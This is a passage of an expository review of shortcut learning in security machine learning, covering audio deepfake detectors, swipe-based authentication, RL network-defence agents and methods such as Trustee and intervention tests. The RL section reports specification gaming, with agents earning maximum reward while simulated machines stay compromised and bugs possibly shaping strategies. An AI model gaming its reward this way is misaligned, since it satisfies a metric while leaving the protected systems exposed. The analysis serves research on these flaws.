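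Müller and colleagues accept that the content of silence can be a legitimate clue, and object only to its uneven length. This distinction is sensible because the length of silence at the start of a file depends on when somebody started the recording and whether anyone trimmed it, neither of which has much to do with the voice. Other datasets support this view. In In-the-Wild, a collection of recordings of public figures, Elabid and Arar found a median leading silence of zero for genuine clips and 0.24 seconds for fakes. Simple classifiers they trained on the silence at the ends of ASVspoof clips had EERs of 19% to 23% on ASVspoof, but 49% to 58% on In-the-Wild. *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) describes a similar reversal in FakeAVCeleb, a video dataset in which clips with fake audio begin with extra silence.

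Pauses within sentences are a better clue, but they won't always work. In another dataset that Zhang and colleagues checked, one text-to-speech system, based on Tacotron 2, produced about as much silence as real speakers. Zhang and colleagues also showed that attackers can fool detectors by adding silence to both ends of a fake.

### What later ASVspoof editions changed

For the 2021 edition, the organisers added test clips with the non-speech parts removed. The teams did not know about these clips, which did not count towards the rankings. The overview *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) reports that the ten best systems did clearly worse on them, especially against text-to-speech. The main tests kept the silence, so a team could still benefit from it. Müller and colleagues' one-number network had EERs of 19.9% and 17.4% on the preliminary data for two of the 2021 tasks.

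A new task on compressed audio added recordings from two Voice Conversion Challenges (VCC), which had used different speakers and recording conditions. Teams had trained their systems only on speech from the 2019 dataset. The table gives the equal error rate (EER), in per cent, of the best system and of a score based only on the share of non-speech in each uncompressed clip.

| Source of genuine clips | Source of fake clips | Best system | Share of non-speech only |
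|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | VCC 2018 and 2020 | 0.6 | 9.2 |
| VCC 2018 | All sources | 23.4 | 44.2 |
| VCC 2020 | All sources | 17.0 | 51.1 |

The best system handled unfamiliar fakes well but often mistook unfamiliar genuine speech for fake. It had apparently learned what genuine clips in the 2019 dataset sound like. The organisers suspect that it relied partly on silence, since the share of non-speech alone could distinguish genuine ASVspoof clips from genuine VCC 2018 clips with an EER of 11.9%. However, the two right-hand columns are only loosely correlated, and the sources also differ in microphones, rooms and speakers.

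ASVspoof 5 replaced the source recordings with crowdsourced speech from far more speakers in varied acoustic conditions (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, *ASVspoof 5*, 2024). This variety makes it less likely that one habit, such as pausing before speaking, marks every genuine clip. According to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), the organisers also compressed both genuine and fake clips, so signs of compression alone should not reveal which clips are fake.

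Researchers still use the 2019 dataset, which *Not All Attacks Are Learned Equally in Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) calls a widely used training benchmark. *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) is more cautious, training on ASVspoof 5 and including the hidden 2021 clips in its tests to block the silence shortcut.

### Recent detectors on unfamiliar recordings

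Most of the recent detectors build on large speech models pre-trained on unlabelled recordings. Elabid and Arar tested one such model, WavLM. They left the model unchanged and trained small classifiers on the output of each of its 12 layers. The table shows the EER, in per cent, for one classifier on the fourth layer, which an earlier study had found best for unfamiliar data.

| Training clips | Test clips | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild |
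|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1.5 | 18.3 |
| Original | Trimmed | 7.8 | 17.6 |
| Trimmed | Original | 5.4 | 16.9 |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 6.0 | 15.1 |

Pre-training did not stop the classifiers from relying on the silence at the ends of clips. Trimming that silence from only the ASVspoof test clips raised the equal error rate (EER) of classifiers trained on the original clips by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. But silence explains only a small part of the failure on In-the-Wild. A classifier trained on clips without the silence at the ends still had an EER of 15.1% there. This was about three points lower than the original classifier's EER, a difference within the uncertainty of a test with 54 speakers in each class.

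In other recent tests, detectors scored well on ASVspoof and worse elsewhere. *DetectZoo* (2026) ran six detectors on 1,000 clips from ASVspoof 2019, and all had an AUC above 0.978. In a separate comparison, a detector built on another pre-trained model had an EER of 12.8% on the Fake-or-Real dataset. In *Diffusion Reconstruction towards Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a baseline detector had an average EER of 36.8% on fakes made with neural audio codecs, which the paper's own method reduced to 27.1%. Neither result shows that the detectors learned a shortcut, because concept drift could have the same effect.

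A 2026 competition provides clearer evidence that new datasets still contain artefacts. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes an entry with a rule for catching resampled fakes by their sample rate, the number of measurements per second of sound. The team left the rule out of its internal tests because it made detecting such fakes trivial. In the official results, the entry wrongly flagged 11.25% of genuine clips from a source it had not encountered. The team says this error rate may be connected with the 12.5% of test files that had a non-standard sample rate.

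These tests all used research systems and public data, so they do not measure the error rates of the voice checks that banks or call centres use.

### Swipes that reveal the phone

In touch authentication, a phone records the position, pressure and timing of each swipe, and a classifier verifies the user by comparing them with the owner's usual gestures. The checks can continue after login, so the phone could lock if somebody else picks it up.

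A real impostor would be using the owner's phone. But in a dataset collected from volunteers with various phones, most of the "impostor" swipes come from a different phone model than the owner's. Screen size, touch sensors and the way people hold a phone all affect the measurements, so a classifier can reject many impostors by recognising the device.

Georgiev and colleagues collected 1.17 million swipes from 470 people with nine iPhone models, over periods of up to 31 days. They trained a classifier for each user to distinguish that user's swipes from other people's. They compared users of a single phone model with an equally large group drawn from all the models. The table gives the average EER in per cent for some of the phones.

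| Phone model | Users | One model only | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 6s | 70 | 12.3 | 8.8 |
| iPhone 7 | 73 | 11.8 | 8.7 |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 50 | 11.6 | 9.1 |
| iPhone X | 71 | 13.1 | 8.8 |
| iPhone XS | 34 | 13.6 | 9.1 |

Mixing phone models lowered the equal error rate by 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points across the nine phones, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them. The abstract gives a range of 3.2 to 5.8 points, which does not match the detailed results.

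A second experiment confirmed that swipes can reveal the phone model. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the phone model from a single swipe and tested it on people who were not in the training data. It was right 44% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. For three phone models with the same screen size and resolution, it was right 49% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Swipes in a dataset that mixes phone models can therefore still reveal the device, even when the screens match.

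Georgiev and colleagues note that the phone is more legitimate evidence when the attacker logs in remotely from another device. Even then, it is evidence only about the device, and an attacker who knows which model the owner has could use the same model or imitate its data.

### Training and test swipes from the same session

A person's swipes are more alike within one session than across several days, perhaps because the person holds the phone the same way or performs the same task. If the training and test sets both contain swipes from the same session, the classifier can use these temporary similarities to recognise the owner. Georgiev and colleagues compared five ways of dividing data from 409 people who had completed at least two sessions.

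| Division of each user's swipes | Average EER (%) |
|---|---|
| First half of one session for training, second half for testing | 5.6 |
| Random swipes from all sessions | 6.4 |
| Earlier swipes for training, later ones for testing | 8.6 |
| Whole sessions, earlier ones for training | 10.1 |
| Whole sessions, chosen at random | 10.2 |

The third method does better than the last two because the cut between earlier and later swipes can fall in the middle of a session. The lower error rates of the first three methods probably come from training and testing on swipes from the same session, rather than just from the same period. If people's gestures had gradually changed over the month, training on sessions from throughout that period should have helped, but in the last two rows it made no difference.

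A related mistake is to train the classifier on swipes from people who later act as impostors, since a real system would rarely have samples from its attacker. With 40 users, this mistake lowered the EER by 2.55 percentage points. The effect shrank as the number of users grew, because each impostor then made up a smaller part of the training data.

Georgiev and colleagues then tested the evaluation choices in combination, using 40 users each time. The average EER was 4.9% with mixed phone models, randomly selected swipes and impostors included in the training data. It rose to 13.8% with one phone model, separate sessions for training and testing, and impostors absent from the training data. Three other kinds of classifier showed similar gaps of 9.0 to 10.4 percentage points, so the problem is not specific to one learning algorithm.

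These choices were common in the 30 studies from 2012 to 2021 that the team reviewed. About 28% mixed phone models without separating them in the analysis, and 80% included impostors in the training data. Eighteen percent chose training swipes at random, and 30% did not clearly explain their choice. The median study had only 40 users and two sessions. Published EERs in the field ranged from 0% to 22.1%, but test designs differed so much that it is hard to tell which system was better.

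Georgiev and colleagues expect random divisions of the data and known impostors to also distort tests of face recognition and typing patterns. They are less sure about mixed devices, whose effect may depend on how much the sensor influences each kind of measurement.

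## Network-defence agents trained on rewards that miss compromises

Most of the systems described so far only decide whether something is an attack. A network-defence agent also has to respond, and it learns how through reinforcement learning, which uses a numerical reward instead of labels. Researchers train these agents in simulators because trial and error would damage a live network. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) say they know of no defender in production that learned its responses through reinforcement learning, so the evidence comes from research systems.

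### Scanning, restoring and placing decoys

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) trained defenders in a simple simulator called Yawning Titan. The network is a chain of 2 to 50 machines, and an attacker enters at a fixed machine and spreads along the chain. At each step, the attacker attacks with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing. Its attacks never fail. The defender scans the network, restores a machine to a clean state or, in some experiments, places a decoy. It then receives a reward and an observation listing the links between machines and each machine's status. Training adjusts the defender's policy over many 100-step episodes to increase the total reward.

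The designer of the simulator decides what earns a reward. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, give a typical example: −2 when a machine is compromised, −1 for restoring a machine and +0.1 for not intervening. These numbers set an exchange rate between damage and repairs. If the defender knows that a machine is compromised, leaving it alone for one step gives −2 + 0.1 = −1.9, and restoring it gives −1, so restoring is better. If the defender only suspects a compromise, with probability q, then restoring is better when

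−1 > −2q + 0.1, which means q > 0.55.

This calculation covers only one step ahead, but in it, raising the restore penalty from 1 to 1.5 would raise the required certainty from 55% to 80%, whether or not the designer intended that.

### The prices in CAGE 2

CAGE is a series of public competitions in autonomous network defence, and many researchers use the second one, CAGE 2, as a benchmark. Its simulated company has 13 machines in three subnets. The attacker starts on a user's machine and moves through the enterprise servers towards an operational server, which it tries to disrupt. The standard reward consists only of penalties, so the best possible total is 0.

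| Event | Penalty | Value in restores |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls a user machine for one step | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Attacker controls an enterprise server for one step | 1 | 1 |
| Attacker controls the operational server for one step | 1 | 1 |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 10 | 10 |
| Defender restores any machine | 1 | 1 |

*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) explains that restoring a machine carries a penalty because it interrupts the machine's service for one step. But the penalty for restoring a user machine is as large as the penalty for leaving it compromised for ten steps. If the attacker usually retakes the machine in fewer than ten steps, the defender has no incentive to restore it unless the defender also learns that the attacker reaches the servers through user machines.

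Bates and colleagues think the penalty for restoring machines biased the defenders they trained. With the standard reward, defenders restored enterprise servers 57 times per episode and user machines 16 times. When the reward had no such penalty, they restored enterprise servers 3 times and user machines 63 times, and total restores fell from 86 to 66.

In Yawning Titan's original reward, as Bates and colleagues describe it, compromised machines incur no penalty until the attacker holds more than 30% of the network, and doing nothing earns 0.5 per step. Under these two terms alone, a defender could earn reward by ignoring an attack in its early stages. The full reward has other terms, and the researchers trained their agents on a simplified version without the 30% threshold.

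### Compromised and restored within one step

A more basic problem is that a reward can miss a compromise altogether. Both simulators normally let the attacker move first in each step and the defender second, and only then calculate the reward and the observation. Suppose that two machines are compromised at the start of a step:

| Moment in the step | Machines compromised |
|---|---|
| Start | 2 |
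| After the attacker takes another machine | 3 |
| After the defender restores a machine | 2 |

The reward and the observation reflect only the last row, so they are the same as if the attacker had done nothing and the defender had left the machines alone. On a real network, the attacker might have used the interval to copy files or steal passwords.

Bates and colleagues therefore propose a *ground truth score*, the larger of the number of compromised machines within the step and the number at its end:

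Score(t) = max(m_within(t), m_end(t)).

In the example, the score is max(3, 2) = 3. A lower score is better. The score does not depend on the training reward, so it can compare agents trained on different rewards. Computing it requires complete knowledge of the simulated network, which no defender has in practice, so the researchers recommend it only for evaluation and reward design.

An agent's reward can differ greatly from its ground truth score. One of the rewards tested pays +1 for every step that ends with no machine compromised. With the attacker moving first, agents trained on this reward earned the maximum of 100 per episode, even though the attacker had taken a machine in about 90 of the 100 steps (an average ground truth score of 0.90). The defender had restored the machine each time before the reward was calculated.

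The reward also depends on who moves first. If the defender moves first, has no decoys and restores the compromised machine in every step, the best possible score is still 0.90. But the attacker then has the last move in each step, so only about 10 steps in 100 end with a clean network. The total reward would be about 10 instead of 100 for equally good security.

### Results for sparse and dense rewards

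The main experiment compared *sparse* rewards, which are non-zero only in a few situations, with *dense* rewards, which give feedback at most steps. The researchers trained 25 agents from scratch for each combination of reward, network size and turn order, and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes. The table shows the average ground truth score in Yawning Titan across five network sizes, with decoys available. In the last column, the attacker and defender alternated who moved first, so the attacker sometimes acted twice in a row.

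| Reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: +1 if no machine is compromised | 0.90 | 0.27 | 6.91 |
| Sparse: +1 if none, −1 if all | 0.90 | 0.61 | 4.50 |
| Sparse: −1 if all machines are compromised | 9.31 | 9.01 | 12.54 |
| Dense: −1 per compromised machine | 4.13 | 2.98 | 11.75 |
| Dense: the same, plus charges for actions | 5.65 | 3.99 | 13.24 |

(The paper's overall average for the last reward is 6.21, but its results by turn order and by network size both average 7.63.)

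The two sparse rewards, given for a clean network, produced the best results in every reported comparison. On 50 machines with the attacker moving first, all 25 agents trained on each of them reached the best possible score, and no agent trained on the other rewards did. But sparse rewards did not make the agents reliable. With alternating turns on 50 machines, agents trained on the better of the two still left an average of 18 machines compromised.

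Dense rewards may have done worse partly because their penalties add up to hundreds of points per episode. The researchers used the training software's default settings throughout, and they found that adding a constant to a sparse reward could ruin training under those settings. The results therefore do not show that dense rewards failed because they described the goal badly, and a penalty of 1 per compromised machine describes it quite accurately. A second training algorithm also did better with the rewards for a clean network, but it too ran on largely default settings.

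A badly scaled reward can lower a defence agent's score about as much as one whose penalties have the wrong relative sizes. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) divided every penalty in CAGE 2 by ten, which left their relative sizes unchanged. Against an attacker that explores each subnet thoroughly, the average score fell from −17.0 to −43.7 on the original scale. When they multiplied all the penalties except the smallest by ten, which did change the relative sizes, the score was −42.2.

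The second simulator in the 2026 study was MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2 with several bugs removed. Sparse rewards had a much smaller advantage there.

| Measure | +1 for a clean network | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average ground truth score | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| Average score in the worst 5% of cases | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server per episode | 0.28 | 0.03 |
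| Times the attacker controlled an enterprise server | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Times the attacker controlled a user machine | 20.64 | 4.20 |

(Because the attacker's first foothold is permanent, a "clean network" here means that the attacker has not got beyond the user subnet.)

Bates and colleagues consider the sparse policy better aligned with security because it mostly confined the attacker to user machines. That is debatable, since the same policy let the attacker disrupt the most important server about nine times as often, and its worst cases were worse. The ground truth score corrects the timing problem, but it counts a user's laptop and the operational server as one machine each, so somebody still has to decide which machines matter most.

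### Whether agents exploited the gap

The Yawning Titan agents that looked perfect did not exploit the gap in the reward, which would have meant allowing avoidable compromises because the reward did not count them. The researchers calculated that no defender could score better than 0.90 when the attacker moved first. These agents reached that limit, so the compromises the metric missed were ones they could not have prevented.

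However, the turn order shaped what the agents learned. When the attacker moved first, the agents restored a machine in all 100 steps and never placed a decoy. When the defender moved first, they placed decoys in 99 of the 100 steps. Real attackers and defenders do not take turns, so both strategies are partly an artefact of the simulator. The researchers tested agents only in the turn order they had trained on, so it is unknown how much worse each strategy would perform in the other order.

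The results with the sparse negative reward come closer to specification gaming, where an agent satisfies the wording of its objective but not the purpose. This reward penalises only the loss of the whole network. When the attacker moved first and decoys were available, agents trained on it had an average reward of 0.0, the maximum, while 9.3 machines were compromised per step. Protecting more machines could not have raised their reward. A defender that moves second could let the attacker take every machine and then restore one to avoid the penalty. Bates and colleagues do not report whether any agent did this.

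The question remains open for MiniCAGE because nobody has calculated the best possible score, and the paper does not separate compromises hidden within steps from those still present at the end.

### Simulator bugs and the scores they changed

Bugs in the CAGE simulators have affected results. The winning entry in the CAGE 2 competition was trained on a version in which one attack always failed on two of the user machines and the first observation wrongly showed that the attacker had scanned every machine. After the organisers fixed both faults, Bates and colleagues could not reproduce the winner's score. Their retrained agent averaged −15.99 over 100 steps against an attacker that heads for the operational server, compared with the winner's −13.76. When they trained on the faulty version, they reproduced the original result.

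This does not prove that the winner exploited a bug, because an attack that always fails on two machines makes the task easier for every defender, including one that has learned nothing about the fault. The 2023 paper also suggests that defenders in the first CAGE competition may have developed unorthodox strategies that exploited bugs. It offers this as a possible reason why rewarding exploration helped there, but does not examine any such strategy.

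*CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) describes further faults in CAGE 2. Only some kinds of attack reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine, and the defender's observation did not show attacks on some machines. Like the timing problem, these faults could leave a compromise out of both the reward and the observation. Emerson and colleagues think the bugs probably influenced defenders' strategies, but they give no example.

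The fourth competition's simulator has the opposite problem, because it penalises repairs that never happen. An action can take several steps, and the simulator discards any new order sent to a defender that is still busy. But Rice and colleagues found that it deducts one point for each discarded restore, a penalty missing from the reward tables in its documentation. The standard observation also does not show whether a defender is busy.

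The two leading public defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, both contain hand-written code that reads the busy signal directly. When Rice and colleagues switched off this check in H-MARL Expert, it lost another 146 points per episode, more than doubling its total loss. The simulator still carried out the same actions at every step, so the network was defended just as well. Restore penalties also account for 40 of the 51 points separating the two defenders. Some of those penalties may be justified by the disruption that restoring causes, but the ranking does not reliably show which defender stops more attacks.

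None of these papers shows that a defender exploited a bug. Researchers would have to show that a trained defender chose particular actions because of the fault, and a changed score alone doesn't show that. In one experiment, Bates and colleagues added a bonus for steps without a penalty and saw no sign that agents avoided scanning suspicious machines in order to collect it, but they judged this mainly from scores. Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about agents trained to attack, warning in *Unveiling the Black Box* that such an agent could repeat harmless connections that raise its reward without advancing the attack.

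### Defenders on changed networks

A defender may also depend on details of one simulated network. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) tested their own CAGE 2 entries on three modified networks. Two of the changes swapped the names of machines with different operating systems, and the third gave the attacker more routes. The table shows total penalties for the entry that finished second in the competition and for a simpler one.

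| Network | Second-place entry | Simpler entry |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −57 | −73 |
| Four user machines swapped | −141 | −95 |
| Two enterprise servers swapped | −172 | −166 |
| More routes for the attacker | −71 | −74 |

(The paper gives −166.2 for the second-place entry after the first swap, but its six component results add up to −140.9.)

In CAGE 2, the observation is a list of 52 bits, and each position always describes the same machine. The defenders had learned responses to particular positions, such as which decoy to place, and these became wrong when the machines changed places. A hand-written rule that restores machines after an alert stayed within a few per cent of its original score, although that score was far worse, at −824. Wolk and colleagues think swapped machines are unlikely in practice, because defenders usually know what their machines are. They think unknown routes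 are more likely, and these did much less damage.

### Defenders against changed attackers

Wolk and colleagues also tested an attacker that wastes time by attacking machines it already controls. It did less damage than the original attacker against all three untrained defenders, including one that did nothing, but five of the six trained defenders did worse against it. The second-place entry's penalty rose from 19.5 to 26.8, still far lower than the untrained defenders' penalties. The new attacker sometimes retook machines it had lost. The original never did, so the trained defenders had not learned to expect this.

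In the fourth competition, Rice and colleagues replaced the standard attacker with one that gains full control of machines faster and disrupts services more often. The losses of both leading defenders rose about sixfold, from 187 to 1,116 points for KEEP and from 136 to 843 for H-MARL Expert. This is weaker evidence of overfitting than the previous comparison, because even an ideal defender might have lost more points to the more dangerous attacker.

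### Advice from 25 specialists

Hicks and colleagues based their guidance on an online workshop held in November 2025 for 25 specialists from universities, companies and government. They warn that training in simple simulators takes little compute, but that these simulators can contain artefacts, and agents that learn from them may perform very well in the simulator and unpredictably on a real network. They advise developers to check a simulator's observations, actions and rewards against real or closely emulated systems, and to use attackers that vary their strategy. They expect defenders trained against simple, predictable attackers to be brittle, and suggest that language models could play more adaptable ones. They also recommend simulating ordinary users, because a defender trained without them may learn to stop attacks by blocking legitimate traffic.

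Hicks and colleagues also advise against giving the agent "magic" observations, such as a direct statement that a machine is compromised, which no monitoring tool could supply reliably. They suggest avoiding fixed turns where possible and otherwise testing how much the policy depends on them. For rewards, they prefer a few goal-based signals to a long list of individual rewards and penalties.

The guidance is expert opinion. It does not independently confirm the results on turn order and sparse rewards, because Bates, Hicks and their co-authors wrote much of the research behind those two recommendations and helped write the guidance. The advice to measure more than reward has broader support, because the CAGE 4 audit of a different simulator reached a similar conclusion. Hicks and colleagues suggest recording which machines the attacker reaches, how often and by what kind of attack.

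## How such shortcuts are found

A trained classifier, unlike a simulator's code, contains no written rules, so researchers have to infer them from its behaviour. Surrogate trees and attribution methods are good at identifying features that a model may be relying on. To show that the model does depend on such a feature, researchers have to change the feature or the data and measure the effect.

### How Trustee builds a tree

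Trustee, the tool that Jacobs and colleagues used on the VPN, Heartbleed, nPrintML and Kitsune detectors, needs only a model's outputs, so it works on any kind of model. It takes a dataset, normally the training data, and follows these steps:

1. Run the model on every sample and record its outputs, which replace the true labels.
2. Draw a random 30% of the samples and divide them into a training part and a test part.
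3. Fit a decision tree to the training part with CART, a standard algorithm that picks the best single comparison at each node.
4. Find the test samples on which the tree and the model disagree, and add copies of them to the dataset so that later draws contain more of them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 fifty times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
6. Cut this tree down to the k branches that classify the most samples.
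7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 ten times and return the pruned tree that agrees most often with the others.

The numbers are the suggested starting values, with k = 10, and they mean fitting 500 trees.

For a classifier, fidelity is an F1 score with the model's outputs in place of the true labels. With two classes it is

fidelity = 2n_both / (2n_both + n_tree + n_model),

where n_both is the number of samples that the tree and the model both flag, n_tree the number that only the tree flags and n_model the number that only the model flags. If they agree on 90 alarms and each raises 10 more that the other does not, fidelity is 180/200 = 0.90. The true labels play no part, so a tree can copy an inaccurate model perfectly.

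Copying the disagreements made the Heartbleed tree about 20% smaller and raised its fidelity by 2% to 3%. The ten repetitions protect against an unlucky draw. When Jacobs and colleagues switched them off and ran Trustee 50 times on the Heartbleed detector, most trees agreed well with the rest, but a few averaged only about 80% agreement.

Pruning a decision tree makes it easier to read but can remove the rule for a rare class. The Heartbleed rule remained after pruning to three branches only because the researchers had first balanced the 14 classes, so that each made up about 7% of the samples.

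### Why a perfect tree can miss a rule

Suppose that two features, a and b, are both 1 in every attack and both 0 in every harmless connection. If CART splits on a, the classes are already separate and it has no reason to test b. The resulting tree, "flag if a = 1", has a fidelity of 1 to each of these four models:

| Model's actual rule | Verdict on an attack after changing a to 0 | Verdict on an attack after changing b to 0 |
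|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | Harmless | Attack |
| b = 1 | Attack | Harmless |
| a = 1 or b = 1 | Attack | Attack |
| a = 1 and b = 1 | Harmless | Harmless |

In every sample of the dataset, a and b have the same value, so the models' outputs on it do not reveal which of the four rules a model uses. Trustee's repetitions do not help, because they compare outputs, and a tree that tests a agrees with a tree that tests b on every sample. The VPN detector behaved like the "or" model, since overwriting the tree's three bytes left its classifications unchanged.

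Jacobs and colleagues treat a small tree with high fidelity as a warning sign, but they add that the task may just be easy enough not to need machine learning. An expert has to decide which explanation is right, and Trustee helps by plotting the distributions of the tree's features so that the expert can compare them with real traffic. A single shortcut is enough to show that a model is untrustworthy, but an expert who finds none cannot conclude that the model is sound.

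### What token scores revealed about VulDeePecker

Arp and colleagues examined VulDeePecker, the neural network that looks for memory errors in source code, with an attribution method called *layer-wise relevance propagation*. The method works backwards from the network's output, dividing it at each layer among the inputs that contributed to it, until each token has a score. The researchers took the ten highest-scoring tokens in each code snippet. INT1, a placeholder for a number, was among the ten in 70.8% of snippets, an opening bracket in 61.1% and a comma in 26.0%.

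The high rank of brackets is weaker evidence than it looks, because common tokens have more chances to appear in the top ten. If a snippet has 50 tokens and five are opening brackets, ten tokens picked at random would include at least one opening bracket 69% of the time.

The placeholders are also hard to interpret. Many stood for buffer sizes, the artefact in this dataset, but VulDeePecker's preprocessing had replaced the numbers, so the network could not distinguish an array of 32 characters from one of 100. The token scores therefore do not show that the network exploited specific buffer sizes.

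Comparing the network with simpler models gave better evidence. True-positive rates in the table are at a false-positive rate of 2.9%.

| Model | Parameters | AUC | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 1,200,000 | 0.984 | 0.818 |
| Linear model on runs of three tokens | 66,000 | 0.986 | 0.963 |
| Automatically chosen standard models | 850,000 | 0.982 | 0.894 |

The linear model ignores the order of the runs, so a model can score well on this dataset without following the logic of the code. This suggests, but does not prove, that the network also scores well without following that logic. The packet count that outscored Kitsune is similarly limited as evidence about how Kitsune works.

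### Classifiers given only word counts

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) removed even more of the code's structure by training a classifier only on how often each word occurs in a function, and not on the order of the words. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

| Dataset and measure | Best published model | Word counts only |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul, F1 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
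| Devign, F1 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Devign, accuracy | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| DiverseVul, F1 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

Accuracy is easier to interpret than F1 for Devign, because flagging every function in a balanced dataset would give an F1 of 0.67.

The researchers had also checked by hand whether the functions could be judged from their own code. Of 300 functions labelled as vulnerable, only 151 were, and none of the 151 could be identified as vulnerable without seeing other code. One, for example, crashes if another part of the program passes it a zero, but whether that can happen depends on the rest of the program. For 82 of 90 functions labelled as secure, the researchers could invent surrounding code that would make them vulnerable. Yet 88% of the 81 papers they found on the subject in leading venues from 2020 to 2024 asked models to judge single functions.

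This makes an F1 of 0.96 suspicious, but it doesn't make every good score spurious. A function that copies data without checking its length is riskier than one that checks, even if nobody can be certain about either, and some of the counted words may be the names of risky operations. Risse and colleagues state in their introduction that published models rely on spurious features, but later concede that they have not proved this. The later wording fits their experiment, which shows that a model with no information about a program's structure can score well on two of the three datasets.

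### Planted shortcuts that explanations missed

Much of the evidence on whether explanations reveal shortcuts comes from pictures, because researchers can plant a known mark in them. In *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts*, Müller, Burgert and colleagues (2023) gave the training pictures in each class their own mark. The marks were a few dust-like pixels, a slight colour shift, a lens effect at the border or a faint pattern like that of a faulty camera sensor. The colour shift cut accuracy on unmarked pictures by at least 45% in all four datasets. On chest X-rays, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 34.1%, about the level of guessing.

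The researchers then produced heatmaps, which show how strongly each part of a picture influenced the output. They measured how much each model's heatmaps differed from those of a model trained on clean pictures. The heatmaps of two clean models also differ somewhat, so the table includes a second clean model for comparison.

| Attribution method | Second clean model | Dust | Colour shift | Lens | Sensor |
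|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 7.5 ± 2.3 | 9.1 ± 2.4 | 8.4 ± 2.4 | 8.1 ± 2.3 | 15.9 ± 1.9 |
| Saliency maps | 9.7 ± 2.5 | 11.7 ± 2.7 | 10.8 ± 2.7 | 10.5 ± 2.6 | 11.2 ± 2.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 24.8 ± 7.8 | 24.4 ± 7.8 | 24.9 ± 7.8 | 25.0 ± 7.7 | 40.2 ± 9.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.7 ± 0.4 | 1.5 ± 0.5 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 2.6 ± 0.3 |

The sensor pattern stood out with three of the four methods. The colour shift and the lens effect were within the normal variation between clean models every time. Müller and colleagues write in their abstract that even simple shortcuts are hard to detect this way, and in their conclusion that explanations can indicate them. Each statement is true of some shortcuts in the table. A colour shift affects the whole picture, so a heatmap may have no particular place to highlight. The measurement also requires a clean model, which someone checking a real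 system would not have.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether people notice a shortcut. They asked 200 participants to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a model before, and some of the 200 knew what kinds of shortcut to look for. The table gives median ratings.

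| Explanation provided | Sound model, participants not warned | Shortcut model, participants not warned | Shortcut model, participants warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the shortcut model. The explanations helped somewhat even without a warning, as people with heatmaps or concept scores rated the shortcut model a point lower than the sound one, but a rating of 3 would not keep a faulty model out of use.

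In a separate part of the study, heatmaps also gave false alarms, often highlighting a hospital tag on an X-ray even when the model did not use it. An analyst who already suspects a visible feature could therefore wrongly conclude that a sound model relies on it.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that explanations contain more information than people can see. For each of three planted marks, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without. A separate classifier learned to tell the two groups apart from a single explanation. On new models, it was right 71% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This supports their argument, but the classifier needed many example models with the same shortcut, which an analyst with one model and an unknown shortcut does not have.

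Network features have names, so explanations that use them may be easier to read than heatmaps. None of these image studies tested this, and the advantage does not apply to detectors that take raw bytes as input.

### What intervention tests can prove

Adebayo and colleagues needed to know which of their own models really relied on a planted mark, and they did not use explanations to find out. They added the mark to pictures without it and counted how many changed class. If c is the class that carried the mark s during training, the score for a model f is

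score = P(f(x with s added) = c | f(x) ≠ c).

In one study, a model counted as relying on the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every mark and class. Skylight's researchers did much the same to Cylance's detector when they added text from a game to malware.

This is one of several interventions, and they answer different questions.

| Test | If the score falls | If the score stays the same |
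|---|---|---|
| Alter the feature in the test data and keep the model | The model depends on the feature, or the altered samples are unrealistic | The model can manage without the feature, perhaps by using a substitute |
| Remove the feature and retrain | The remaining features do not fully replace it | The remaining features carry enough information, legitimate or not |
| Test the same model on independent data | Something the model learned does not carry over | The rule works on both sources, or both share the artefact |

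In the code authorship experiment, altering and retraining measured different things. The 48% loss without retraining measured how much the models relied on unused code, while the 6% to 7% loss after retraining measured how much information the rest of the code lacked. Retraining alone would have led a researcher to conclude that the templates hardly mattered.

Altered samples should remain plausible, so values copied from real samples of the other class are safer than random ones, and fields that depend on one another, such as a packet's length and checksum, have to change together. If altering one feature has no effect, several should be altered at once, since that is the only way to expose the "or" model described above.

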